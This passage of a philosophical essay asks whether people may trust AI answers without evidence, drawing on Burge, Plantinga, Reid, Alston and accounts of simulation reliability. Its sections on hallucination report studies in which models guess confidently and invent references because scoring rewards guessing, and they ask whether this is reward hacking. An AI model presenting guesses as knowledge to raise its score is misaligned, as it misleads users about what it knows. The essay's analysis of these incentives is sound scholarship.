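The first step rests on the idea that producing a claim about the world normally takes beliefs, intentions and reasons. Waves, for example, don't wash "the bridge is closed" into the sand. For the second step, Burge holds that a rational being forms mostly true beliefs through abilities such as perception and memory, corrects its mistakes, and doesn't make claims about matters on which it isn't competent. Each step allows for exceptions. The argument doesn't require the source to be human, and Graham remarks that it would cover a Martian or an intelligent blob.

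One objection is that rational beings lie. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of who benefits. A liar may be sensibly serving his own interests, but he is working against that function, so he isn't rational in every respect. A listener may presume that a speaker isn't lying unless she has some sign that he is.

Graham grants the acceptance principle for the sake of argument but doubts that this reply supports it, because things often fail to perform their function. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger, for example, may go off mostly when there is no danger, because a rabbit that flees too often does better than one that flees too rarely. Reason might similarly have the function of presenting truth but do so only often enough to be useful. Graham also distinguishes reason's function of getting its owner to the truth from a supposed function of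 passing the truth on, since a con artist can reason perfectly well about which facts to hide.

Burge later gave up his claim that people can sometimes learn from others without their senses contributing any of the support for the belief. According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, he had decided by 2011 that perception always contributes, which brings him closer to Audi. He kept the acceptance principle, so a person still needs no prior evidence that a speaker is reliable, although she does need to hear or read the words.

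### Burge on computer proofs

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge disputed Tymoczko's claim that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem partly by experiment. He compared the computer with memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician may use a smaller result that she remembers proving yesterday. She does so without arguing that her memory is usually right and that the result is therefore probably true. The result is still supported by yesterday's proof, which her memory has preserved.

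Burge thought a computer could play a similar part in someone's reasoning, and that people may rely on it unless they have grounds for doubt. The computer doesn't need a mind for this. *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (Alvarado 2020) quotes a passage in which Burge extends the entitlement to a "resource for reason" as well as to a rational source.

This fits Appel and Haken's program well. The program tested each arrangement of regions by rules that they had chosen and could have followed by hand, given enough time. This also fits Lean's kernel, which applies logical rules that people chose and can read. It fits a language model much less well. When a model outputs the claim that a theorem is true, nobody can tell which rule, if any, it applied to produce that claim. A mathematician therefore can't treat the claim as the conclusion of reasoning that the machine did on her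 behalf. If the model has written a proof, she can check it with a kernel, but then she is relying on the kernel.

### The dispute over simulations

Scientists also use computers to run simulations, which are much less tidy than proofs. A simulation imitates a process step by step, as when a forecaster's program calculates how the air will move over the next few days. Nobody could follow all the steps, but in 2014 the philosophers Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms argued that Burge's entitlement still covers scientists who rely on simulations. Alvarado reports that they compared simulations with memory and perception, which people trust without inspecting how they work, and with experts, whom people trust without retracing their training.

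Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, replied that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. Alvarado develops this reply in his dissertation, arguing that memory, when it works, gives back what a person put into it, but a simulation alters the mathematics it starts from, so good reasons to believe the equations may not be good reasons to believe the output.

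A program can give a wrong answer even when its equation is correct and it runs exactly as written. Suppose a cup of coffee starts at 100°C in a room at 20°C, and its rate of cooling, in degrees per minute, is always one tenth of the gap between the two temperatures. After half an hour it should be at about 24°C. A simple program calculates this in steps, treating the rate as constant within each step. With one-minute steps it gives 23.4°C, and with five-minute steps 21.3°C. With a single 30-minute step, it calculates that the coffee loses 8 degrees a minute for the whole half hour and ends up at −140°C.

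Real simulations use much better methods than this, but their designers still have to decide how finely to divide time and space, often taking into account what the computer can handle. Alvarado adds that computers round their results at every stage and that programmers make mistakes, citing studies that found errors in one or two of every 100 lines of code. When programmers patch an error, they often introduce another.

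He also thinks the comparison with experts gets science wrong. Scientists don't normally accept each other's results by default. They question each other at conferences, send papers to reviewers and repeat experiments, partly because they know how often ordinary trust misleads people. Galileo's telescope had to win acceptance, and Alvarado thinks simulations should have to do the same. He doesn't think accurate predictions are enough on their own, since people who consult an oracle could defend it the same way.

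Claus Beisbart proposed an intermediate view in 2017. He holds that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if she is justified in believing its equations and has sufficient reason to think that the simulation works as intended, with only small errors at each stage. Alvarado objects that whether simulations work as intended is just what scientists need to find out.

The two sides may be right about different people. A farmer who hears a forecast of frost seems entitled to cover his plants without knowing anything about the program behind it. The forecasters can't rely on that entitlement, because someone has to have compared earlier forecasts with the weather. The farmer also depends on that work, even if he doesn't know about it. Burge's entitlement requires a reliable source, and forecasts are reliable largely because people have spent decades checking and correcting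 them. An untested simulation could produce a forecast that sounded just the same.

### Intelligible whether or not it is right

Language models seem at first to support Barberousse and Vorms's argument. A simulation produces numbers that someone has to interpret, but a chatbot can produce a plain English sentence, such as "This drug is safe to take with alcohol," which is the kind of message the acceptance principle is about.

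But an intelligible answer is a sign of truth only if ignorance would tend to prevent it. Suppose a visitor to a small town asks passers-by when the last bus leaves. One in ten knows, and always says. Of the others, most admit that they don't know, but one in 20 names a wrong time anyway. If somebody names a time, the chance that it is right is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

Only 10% of the townspeople know when the bus leaves, but the visitor can be 69% confident in an answer because most people who don't know keep quiet. If everyone named a time with equal clarity and confidence, she could be only 10% confident.

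A language model that always answers is like the town where everyone names a time. It may be able to answer far more questions than the townspeople, but a clear, confident answer is little evidence that this question was one of them. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess partly because most tests give them no credit for admitting ignorance. If a model declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong, the answers it did give would be more reliable. A user would need evidence to know that her model did this, but Burge's entitlement might not require her to know it.

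None of this means that a language model can't be a rational source. A model that finds a counterexample to an old conjecture is doing something that looks very like reasoning, and Burge's argument allows for rational sources that aren't human, such as Martians. The case for extending the entitlement to a model may be weakest on whether the model is asserting anything. Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, rested the entitlement on a connection between assertion, reason and truth about a subject. The same model will write a correct proof, a parody of one, or a proof with a deliberate mistake for students to find, depending on the request. All three take some competence, but only the first is meant to be true, and a person who finds the text on its own may not know which she is reading.

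The requirement of normal conditions raises a different problem. Graham takes these to be the conditions in which an ability formed, both in human evolution and in a person's own upbringing. People developed their ability to learn from words while living among other people. On his reading of Burge, someone who leaves normal conditions keeps their entitlement if they have no reason to suspect that they have left. So someone who reads an AI-written article about arthritis, believing that a doctor wrote it, may be entitled to accept what it says. It is much less clear that a chatbot user has the same entitlement, because they know that no person is writing the replies.

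A child who learns to talk partly by talking to a machine might be in a better position than either of them, because machines would be part of the conditions in which she learned. The machines would still have to be reliable in those conditions, so growing up with an unreliable chatbot wouldn't entitle her to believe it.

### Speaker, instrument or something else

Whether people need prior evidence about AI might seem to depend on what sort of source it is. Someone who accepts Burge's principle can apply it if an AI's answers are testimony, but if they are instrument readings, she will want to know who calibrated the instrument. The style of the output doesn't show which they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* notes that scientists often display simulation results in the style of instrument output, which makes a calculated air pressure, for example,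 look like a measured one. Chatbots write like people, but this is no better evidence that it is appropriate to trust them as we trust people.

In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020), Billy Wheeler distinguished speakers from instruments by whether they can deceive people. A broken sundial can mislead someone without lying. Since people can design robots to deceive, he concluded that some robots can give testimony. Wheeler's distinction is reasonable, but it gives little support to a default entitlement to trust machines, because a machine counts as a speaker only if it can deceive people.

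Ori Freiman argued in 2023 that beliefs people get from conversational AI fit neither the category of testimony nor that of instruments. Accounts of instruments focus on signs such as the position of a needle and leave out sentences, while accounts of testimony assume a human speaker. He suggested a separate category of *technology-based belief*, for beliefs based on the content of sentences from a nonhuman source. This seems to describe chatbots better. It also means that philosophers can't simply take a rule about evidence from testimony or instruments, and have to argue for one.

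Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems could be *epistemic authorities* in a broad sense. An epistemic authority is roughly a source that knows so much more about a subject than a layperson that the layperson should defer to it. Philosophers usually think of an authority as an expert who has beliefs and intends to share them, but Hauswald's broader sense requires neither. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also from 2025, Benjamin Lange argued that users should weigh an AI authority's answer along with their own reasons rather than let it replace them.

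Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of scans and an AI is right about 95%, each scan has a yes-or-no answer, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 83% of the time, so a doctor who had to choose would do better to accept the AI's answer. She should still form her own opinion, because comparing it with the AI's answer helps identify the scans that most need a third opinion. When the two agree, their answer is wrong only about 1% of the time, but when they disagree, the AI is wrong about 17% of the time. This supports Lange's view.

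The doctor can reason this way only because somebody compared the AI's readings with biopsies or later illness to get the 95% figure. People are entitled to trust an AI that has proved reliable in such tests, but this entitlement depends on the test results, so it is not a default one.

### Indicators of reliability

*Computational reliabilism* doesn't require anyone to decide whether a computer is a speaker or an instrument. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for simulations. They held that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't have to follow the steps. But since she can't see that it is reliable by following them, she has to look for signs outside the simulation. They discuss four:

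- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- robustness, which is whether differently built models give the same result
- the past successes and failures of the methods it uses
- the knowledge of the experts who build and run it

A programmer could have caught the error that put the coffee at −140°C through verification, by running the program again with shorter steps, or through validation, by putting a thermometer in a real cup. Durán and Formanek consider methods like these stronger than expertise alone, which can be idiosyncratic. As an example of robustness, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, while the other moved groups of people between regions. A result that appears in both is less likely to come from a quirk in how one of them was built.

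These signs have to be reliable too. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start by scattering households at random, and if the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, researchers can't trust the outcome. They therefore need grounds for trusting that program, then grounds for trusting those grounds, and so on. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. Presumably it ends with people looking at thermometers, remembering what they saw and reasoning about it. If so, people trust computers because they trust perception, memory and reasoning, and computers are not a basic source. (The chain would look different if AI systems ran the tests, supplied the expertise and wrote up the history.)

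Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. He calls the signs *reliability indicators* and groups them into those about technical performance, the use of scientific knowledge, and the way scientists and others debate and test an algorithm. He draws a comparison with a microscope, which people trust because it follows the laws of optics, because trained researchers use it, and because other scientists can accept or reject what those researchers report.

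Durán uses a notorious program from 2016 to show why technical performance isn't enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals, using more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without criminal convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán takes this to mean that the program was right about 95% of the time. Strictly, it means that, given one photograph from each group, the program would rate the criminal's face as more criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the original photographs.

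The pattern may have had nothing to do with crime. Whether someone has a conviction depends on laws, police and courts, but the program's only input was faces. Durán argues that the program had no connection to what criminologists, psychologists and lawyers know about crime, and that Wu and Zhang were therefore not justified in believing its results.

Durán goes further and claims that justifying an output by pointing to the functions inside the program that produced it is circular. That seems too strong, because an engineer can learn how a program works without believing any of its outputs. The microscope, Durán's own example, owes part of its credibility to optics, which explains what happens inside it. But an account of how Wu and Zhang's program works would explain how it came to label a face criminal without giving any reason to think that faces reveal criminality.

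Durán's definition requires that the algorithm be reliable and that the people who built and maintain it used such indicators. Under this definition, a patient who had never heard of the indicators could be justified in believing an AI's diagnosis, much as the farmer is about the frost. Durán and Formanek require more of researchers, who must have reasons to think their tests are reliable. Computational reliabilism therefore gives a fairly clear argument that AI isn't a basic source of belief, but a much less clear one that ordinary users need evidence before they trust it.

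### What a difference between AI and perception could do

People who reject the comparison between AI and perception usually point to a difference between them, for instance that companies make AI systems but nobody makes eyes. A difference alone doesn't prove much, since eyes and ears also differ, and both are organs of perception. Its significance depends on which of three roles it plays in the argument.

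AI might not be a basic source of belief. For example, a chatbot isn't structurally independent, because people have to read or hear what it produces. If people can test it properly without relying on AI, it isn't unvindicable either. Neither point is a reason to distrust it. People trust thermometers more than their own sense of temperature, even though thermometers aren't basic in any sense.

A difference between people and machines might instead mean that we have no default entitlement to trust AI. If we are entitled to believe what we hear only because our ability to learn from words developed among other people, that entitlement may not extend to machines. Someone who accepts this argument can trust an AI only once she has evidence that it is reliable. This requirement would make little difference for chemistry questions, where such evidence is plentiful, but it could matter a great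 deal for forecasts about more powerful AI systems, where there isn't much.

Finally, a difference might supply a defeater for an entitlement that people do have. To do so, it must give them a reason to think that the AI is wrong about the matter in question, or at least that its answers there are a poor guide to the truth. If a lawyer learns that a model has been inventing court cases, she should stop trusting it about case law, however strong her entitlement was before. Perception has defeaters too. A shopper who notices that a shop has red lighting should stop trusting her eyes about the colour of the shirts, though she can still count the buttons. The shopper can check the colour by carrying a shirt to the window, and the lawyer can look up the case. But if only AI can answer a question, someone who doubts an AI's answer can check it only with another AI.

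## Designed systems and evolved senses

People design AI systems, whereas the senses evolved without a designer, but this difference doesn't clearly favour perception. A company might train a model to please customers or do well in tests, whether or not its answers are true. Natural selection also shaped the senses for something other than truth, since it favoured survival and reproduction. And knowing a designer's aims can be a reason for trust, as it is in part with thermometers.

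Alvin Plantinga, who gave the mapmakers example and replied to the Truetemp case, has a theory in which the design of a source matters a great deal.

### Plantinga's conditions for knowledge

Plantinga's *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) asks what has to be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. He calls the missing ingredient *warrant*, and thinks that a belief has it only if:

- the faculties that produced the belief are working properly
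- they are working in the sort of environment they suit
- the part of their design that produced the belief aims at truth
- the design is a good one, so that beliefs formed this way are very likely to be true

He supports each requirement with a case that satisfies the others. Someone passes a check-up of her mental faculties and then wakes up on a distant planet, where invisible elephants give off radiation that makes human beings believe a trumpet is sounding. Her faculties are working properly, but she is in the wrong environment. If a trumpet happened to be sounding in a soundproof booth nearby, her belief would be true, but she still wouldn't know it. In another case, a seriously ill man may be more confident of recovery than the statistics justify, because optimism helps people survive. His mind may be working just as it should, but the part that produces this belief isn't aimed at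 truth. Finally, an incompetent angel tries to design creatures with true beliefs, but nearly everything they believe is false, and the few beliefs that happen to be true aren't knowledge.

Plantinga calls the way a thing is supposed to work its *design plan*. He allows that evolution might supply one without a designer, but the 2007 article *Reliabilism, proper function, and serendipitous malfunction* objects that his treatment assumes a creator. This dispute does not arise for AI, because people design it. Plantinga's central cases are things people make on purpose, such as radios and aeroplanes, so a language model has a design plan in a more literal sense than an eye does.

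His conditions also apply to the people a believer learns from. If confused but well-meaning parents teach a child mostly falsehoods, the child doesn't know the occasional truth they teach him, even though his own mind is fine. Likewise, a user whose mind is fine could fail to gain knowledge from a model because of how the model works.

Most models easily meet the requirement of working properly. A faulty chip could spoil an answer, but false answers rarely come from faults. Researchers call it a *hallucination* when a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. A person's hallucination usually means that something has gone wrong, but a model that hallucinates is normally working the way its training shaped it.

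The right environment for a model is less straightforward. Presumably a model suits the kinds of question on which training could reward right answers, but it is unclear whether these include any questions that nobody can check. Whether the design aims at truth depends on what training rewards.

### Three things that training rewards

In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a model scores well by giving high probability to whatever text comes next. If a web page contains the false claim that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, the model scores better by predicting that claim. It learns that Paris is the capital of France only because people often write that it is.

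Plantinga would ask whether the true answers are just a by-product. He imagines designing a refrigerator that happens to squawk when a screwdriver touches a certain wire. The squawk follows from the design but isn't part of the plan. Similarly, a brain tumour could cause someone to believe, correctly, that he has one, but Plantinga denies that this belief has warrant.

But companies train models to predict text because it is a good first step towards a program that gives useful answers, and false answers are often useless. Plantinga allows for both immediate and more distant purposes. Kidneys, for example, clean the blood, which helps keep an animal alive. Predicting text is likewise partly a means to true answers, whereas an animal's true beliefs are at most a means to survival.

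After pretraining, a company may reward a model for answers that people like. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggested that this favours true answers only as far as people can tell which answers are true.

The company may also use automatic checks, such as a program that runs the model's code or compares its answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one. Persuasive wording doesn't affect these checks, so they track truth more directly. But they measure only part of what people want. Code can pass every test and still contain a fault that the tests don't cover, and bad reasoning can lead to the right number.

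### Why models guess

None of these rewards necessarily encourages a model to admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They argue that pretraining produces errors like this even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof rests on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them falsehoods picked at random. Anyone can use a model to sort the pile, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

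error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of possible valid statements and E the number of possible false ones. The last term, δ, compares two totals: the probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold, and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

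Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, and the model has to name a date. Nothing in the text favors any of the 365 dates, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model sorts every date as false, including the right one. Half of the statements being sorted are true, so its sorting error is 1/2. Here δ is zero, so the formula gives a writing error of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A date picked at random would be wrong about as often, 364 times in 365.

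To estimate how many facts are like this, they use an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (With a billion training examples, the corrections to this figure other than δ come to about one percentage point.) Models rarely get capital cities wrong, and these appear many times in the text. But the argument doesn't explain why models have invented a great many references, since people repeat the titles of books and articles fairly often. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

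A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing improves a model's expected score even if the chance of being right is only one in 365. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Companies choose between versions of a model partly by such scores. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that this incentive is more direct when a company uses test scores to train a model.

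The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of −0.6 if it guesses (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), while one that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.2. Answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple precaution on four models from 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and declined whenever its two answers disagreed. The precaution cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with a one-point deduction for each wrong answer, it raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52. A company that looked only at accuracy would reject the precaution. When the questions stated how wrong answers would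 be scored, the precaution improved every model's score. Without the precaution, and with penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026) found that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't reliably decline to answer at the right times when told the stakes. When the instructions didn't offer "I abstain" as a reply, asking for more certainty lowered the rate of declining by 5.5 percentage points. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but never ran an experiment to separate their effects. Better scoring might therefore remove most hallucinations or only some.

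### Does the design aim at truth?

In 1896 William James observed that believing truths and avoiding errors are different goals. A person could miss no truths by believing everything, or make no errors by believing nothing. A test that scores only accuracy gives a model credit for true answers and no penalty for false ones, so it rewards only the first goal, although people usually have both in mind when they talk about truth.

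AI companies intend their models to do better than guess. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. But Plantinga distinguishes what a designer wants from what the design does, and adds that computers do what people tell them to do, not what people want. A model trained to guess resembles the angel's badly designed creatures, though its flaw is much milder.

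In *Plantinga-Warrant and Reliabilist Warrant*, Jerome Gellman argues for relaxing Plantinga's theory of warrant, because a reliable faculty sometimes needs no design plan, only somebody's intention that it have the reliable results it does. This suits language models fairly well, since engineers choose how the models are scored in training but nobody plans the billions of parameters that result.

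Having a designer doesn't disqualify AI on either version. Much depends on whether the design is good enough, and that varies by subject. A model's answers about capital cities plausibly meet Plantinga's standard, while its guesses about obscure birthdays don't. Its conclusion about the drug and the rare disease may or may not meet it.

### What evolution rewarded

Graham's rabbit, with its false alarms, illustrates that natural selection doesn't reward true belief as such. If missing a fox is 100 times as bad for the rabbit as running for nothing, it does best to run whenever the chance of a fox is above about 1%. The calculation is the same as for a test with penalties, except that the penalty is for staying put.

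In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) simulated evolution among competing ways of perceiving. Those tuned to the true structure of the world routinely lost to those tuned to fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, except when fitness rose or fell steadily with the quantity perceived.

Suppose pools of water have eight levels of salt, all equally common, and only the middle four are safe to drink. Two creatures each have only two sensations. One has a sensation for the four lowest levels and another for the four highest, which preserves the true order. Half the pools in each group are safe, so when it chooses between two pools, it drinks safely 50% of the time. The other creature has one sensation for the middle levels and one for both extremes. It drinks safely unless both pools are unsafe, which is 75% of the time. It can't tell the saltiest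 pool from the least salty, but it will have more descendants. Lewandowsky's *#interfacetheory* (2015) uses the example of a world where red and green berries are nutritious and blue and yellow ones make animals sick. According to the theory, animals there would evolve to see just two colours, "gred" and "byellue".

Hoffman and his colleagues compare perceptions to icons on a computer screen. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the file isn't. They think space, time and shape are likewise features of how people perceive, so the objects people see resemble reality no more than an icon resembles its file.

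That goes well beyond what the example of the pools shows. Being safe to drink is a real property of water, so the creature that drinks safely is not mistaken. Selection has made it notice fewer facts without making it believe false ones. The creature also uses salt levels for only one purpose. An animal that used them to find the sea as well as to choose a drink would gain from telling more of them apart, and people use their eyes for thousands of purposes.

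Jonathan Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, argues that the whole case for interface theory rests on significant misapprehensions. *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a commentary published by the Psychonomic Society, objects that the theory contradicts itself. Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils and animals, and if fossils are only icons, it is hard to see why anyone should believe what they seem to show. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *Probing the interface theory of perception*, answer their critics and keep their position, but grant that textbooks and intuition are against them.

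Plantinga also worries about evolution, but he takes this worry as a reason to believe in God. According to the Gifford Archives' summary of his book, he holds that a naturalistic theory of knowledge needs a supernatural view of the world. Anyone using his theory to argue that evolved eyes have a better design plan than AI would first have to show, against Plantinga, that unguided evolution can provide a plan aimed at truth.

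Evolution had an advantage over human graders because it selected against harmful misperceptions, such as misjudging the edge of a cliff, however convincing they were. In that respect the senses resemble a model trained with automatic checks, which is some reason to trust them about cliffs, fruit and other animals. It is much less reason to trust people's instincts about atoms or the distant past, where mistakes didn't affect survival. Training likewise gives less reason to trust an AI on questions that no grader could mark.

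### Reid's shop

In 1764, Thomas Reid asked why anyone should trust reason over the senses when "they came both out of the same shop". He argued that a maker who supplied one faulty faculty might well have supplied two. Someone who doubts perception because of where it came from should therefore doubt reason too, though the argument doesn't prove that either is reliable.

AI seems at first to come from the same source as human perception, memory and reasoning, because companies train models on writing that people produced by relying on those faculties. If everyone's eyesight were badly wrong, the writing would be wrong too, and models would probably repeat the mistakes. So it would be odd to trust a model about birds while doubting that anyone has ever seen a bird.

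The argument doesn't work as well in reverse, because good human writing doesn't guarantee a good model. A model pretrained only on true birthdays can still produce false ones. When people discover that a model invents references, they have learned about a fault in how it was made, which gives them no reason to doubt the human writing it was trained on. Reid also told the sceptic that a perceptual belief was "none of my manufacture", which the people who build AI can't say about its answers.

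One could say more loosely that long trial and error produced both brains and models, without anyone planning the details. This is a fair reply to someone who distrusts AI only because no engineer wrote its parameters by hand, since nobody designed the connections in her brain either. But it doesn't address objections about a particular fault in training, such as a reward for guessing.

### Studying where a source came from

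In a passage that Etchegaray quotes in *Reid on Our Mental Constitution*, Reid says he thought nobody could explain the mind's original principles except by "the will of our Maker". Biologists have since explained a good deal about how eyes evolved, but they had to use their own eyes to do so. By contrast, people can study the origins of a model without trusting the model. Kalai and colleagues proved their theorem by mathematical reasoning, and anyone can read a test's scoring rules.

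This difference doesn't by itself stop AI from being basic in Alston's sense. People can also study how a crystal ball was made, but nothing about glassmaking bears on the afterlife, so the gazer's reports of the afterlife still can't be vindicated. AI would be non-basic if a study of its training had favorable results, because the study would then be part of a good argument for the AI's reliability that took no premise from the model.

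The difference does make trust in AI easier to defeat. Suppose an investigator discovers that a company trained its model to give whichever answers about drug safety people found most reassuring. A user who learns this should stop trusting those answers, and she can do that without giving up anything she needs in order to believe the investigator. But if she accepted the interface theory, she would lose much of her reason for believing in the fossils and animals that support it. That doesn't prove her senses are reliable, and if trusting her senses leads her to distrust them, she has a problem even if she can't state it consistently. Still, people normally correct one part of perception by relying on the rest, as when they measure two lines in an optical illusion, whereas outside evidence could discredit an entire AI model at once.

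When a source is easier to defeat, people can also gain more reason to trust it. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is trustworthy about drug safety. Investigators then examine its training, using methods that find a serious fault in 70% of untrustworthy models and wrongly report one in 5% of trustworthy ones. If they report a fault, the chance that the model is trustworthy falls to about 22%. If they don't, it rises to about 93%. Nobody can test perception as a whole from outside in this way.

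The result would apply only to the training that the investigators examined. Plantinga mentions that reversing a circuit can turn a refrigerator into a food warmer, which gives it a new design plan. A company can similarly retrain a model for a new purpose, and the investigators would then have to start again.

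## Whether people could do without AI

A person who stops trusting an AI model can close the program and get on with her day, but she can't give up perception so easily. If she shuts her eyes, she has to find the door by touch. Even if she resolves not to believe her sense of touch, she will probably still stop when she feels the wall.

Some philosophers think people have a right to trust perception without evidence because they need perception. If people don't need AI, that argument doesn't give them a similar right to trust AI.

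### Two conditions for a right to trust

Enoch and Schechter (2008), in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, ask why only some of people's most basic ways of forming beliefs are justified. A woman who sees a wet street concludes that it has rained, because rain is the best explanation. A man might habitually believe the third worst explanation instead. Neither can defend their way of forming beliefs by appealing to anything more basic, yet only hers seems justified.

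Their answer is that a person is justified in using a method as basic, unless she has reasons against it, if reason requires her to pursue some project and:

- she can succeed in the project by using the method
- she can't succeed in it if the method doesn't work

They illustrate the idea with a parable by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A blind man lost in the mountains feels out a path with his stick. The path may end at a cliff, but if there is any way out, it is along the path, so he follows it.

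The required projects plausibly include explaining what goes on around us, deciding what to do and planning for the future. Perception seems to meet both conditions for these projects. If the senses were useless, no one could find out where the door was by any other method. The second condition requires only that no other method would succeed if this one failed, not that every other method fails.

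AI doesn't meet the second condition for everyday explanation. People explained the world around them for thousands of years without it, and they could go on doing so if every AI system turned out to be useless. Enoch and Schechter also set a modest standard of success, which is that a person explains things well enough to make the effort worthwhile. They add that a person can be rational without being an amateur scientist.

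The account also applies only to methods that people use as basic. Suppose someone threatens to make a man misperceive everything unless he adopts a bad way of forming beliefs. If he adopts it because of the threat, he has reasoned his way to it, so it isn't basic for him, and its justification depends on his other methods. An adult who decides to trust AI because nothing else can answer her question has also reasoned her way to it, so on this account she still needs evidence that AI works.

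Someone who has always relied on AI might be unable to do without it. Enoch and Schechter discuss BonJour's clairvoyant and suggest that if a clairvoyant needed his power to find his way around the world, relying on it might be justified in much the way relying on perception is. A person who has had a brain link to an AI since infancy could be in that position, if she couldn't manage without it.

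### Questions beyond unaided human reach

A defender of AI could propose the more ambitious project of understanding things that people can't work out for themselves. AI would be indispensable to that project almost by definition, but this leaves open whether reason requires anyone to pursue it.

People usually seem able to make rational decisions without answers from AI. A patient deciding whether to take a drug that may cause a rare disease can choose sensibly without knowing whether it does. She can weigh the benefit she expects against a small and uncertain risk, as patients do now. Curiosity is a good reason to want to know more, but a person isn't irrational if she never learns what 50,000 medical papers show when taken together.

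Nor does the account help much with forecasts about powerful AI. Suppose a government wants to build a new AI system and only an existing AI can predict whether it will be safe. Enoch and Schechter point out that when a project has an indispensable method, a person can either use the method or give up the project. The need for the method supports trusting it only if reason rules out giving up the project. The government can decide not to build the system. (It has less choice if another country is building one, though it could then prepare for several outcomes instead of believing one forecast.)

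AI may change what reason requires of people, but any obligation to use it would arise because they already have evidence that it is reliable, so the obligation can't replace that evidence. Enoch and Schechter see some appeal in the idea that greater abilities bring greater requirements. A doctor with a microscope does seem obliged to look at the slide, but that is because she has reason to think the microscope works.

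Another problem is that an astrologer could use the same argument, saying that people ought to know the future and that only the stars reveal it in detail. One reply is that reason requires people to plan for the future, not to know it in detail, and they can plan fairly well by expecting familiar patterns to continue. The other reply uses the first condition. Enoch and Schechter imagine a community who always expect patterns to reverse, and who couldn't explain or predict anything if that habit failed. The habit still isn't justified, because they can't succeed by using it, and the same is true of astrology.

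AI might well pass this test, at least on some questions nobody can check, but whether it does depends on whether it works. On this account, a person can be justified in relying on a method without knowing that it meets the conditions. That is reasonable for babies relying on their eyes, but it is little help to someone choosing between an AI and an astrologer. She needs some evidence about which of them works, and once she has it, she doesn't need an argument from indispensability.

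### Alston on religious experience

Alston's 1991 book *Perceiving God* defends a way of forming beliefs as basic, even though many people don't have it. Some Christians take themselves to be directly aware of God, much as people are aware of trees, and they form beliefs from these experiences, such as that God is comforting them. According to *Why Alston's Mystical Doxastic Practice Is Subjective* (Gale 1994), the experience gives a belief initial support, which the religion's own teachings can override. If a Christian seemed to hear God ordering her to poison a neighbour, those teachings would give her good grounds to decide that she was mistaken.

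In *The Initial Question*, Plantinga quotes the book's main thesis. Alston held that it is rational to engage in this practice because it is socially established and "not demonstrably unreliable or otherwise disqualified for rational acceptance". He called this rationality practical but later insisted that he had meant it to bear on whether the practice justifies beliefs.

He answered the complaint that many people have no such experiences by saying that some parts of reality may be accessible only to people who meet certain conditions. Most people can't see a tumour in a scan, for example, but that doesn't count against the radiologists who can. If he is right, an optional source can still be basic, and the fact that many people never use AI isn't a strong objection to AI being a basic source.

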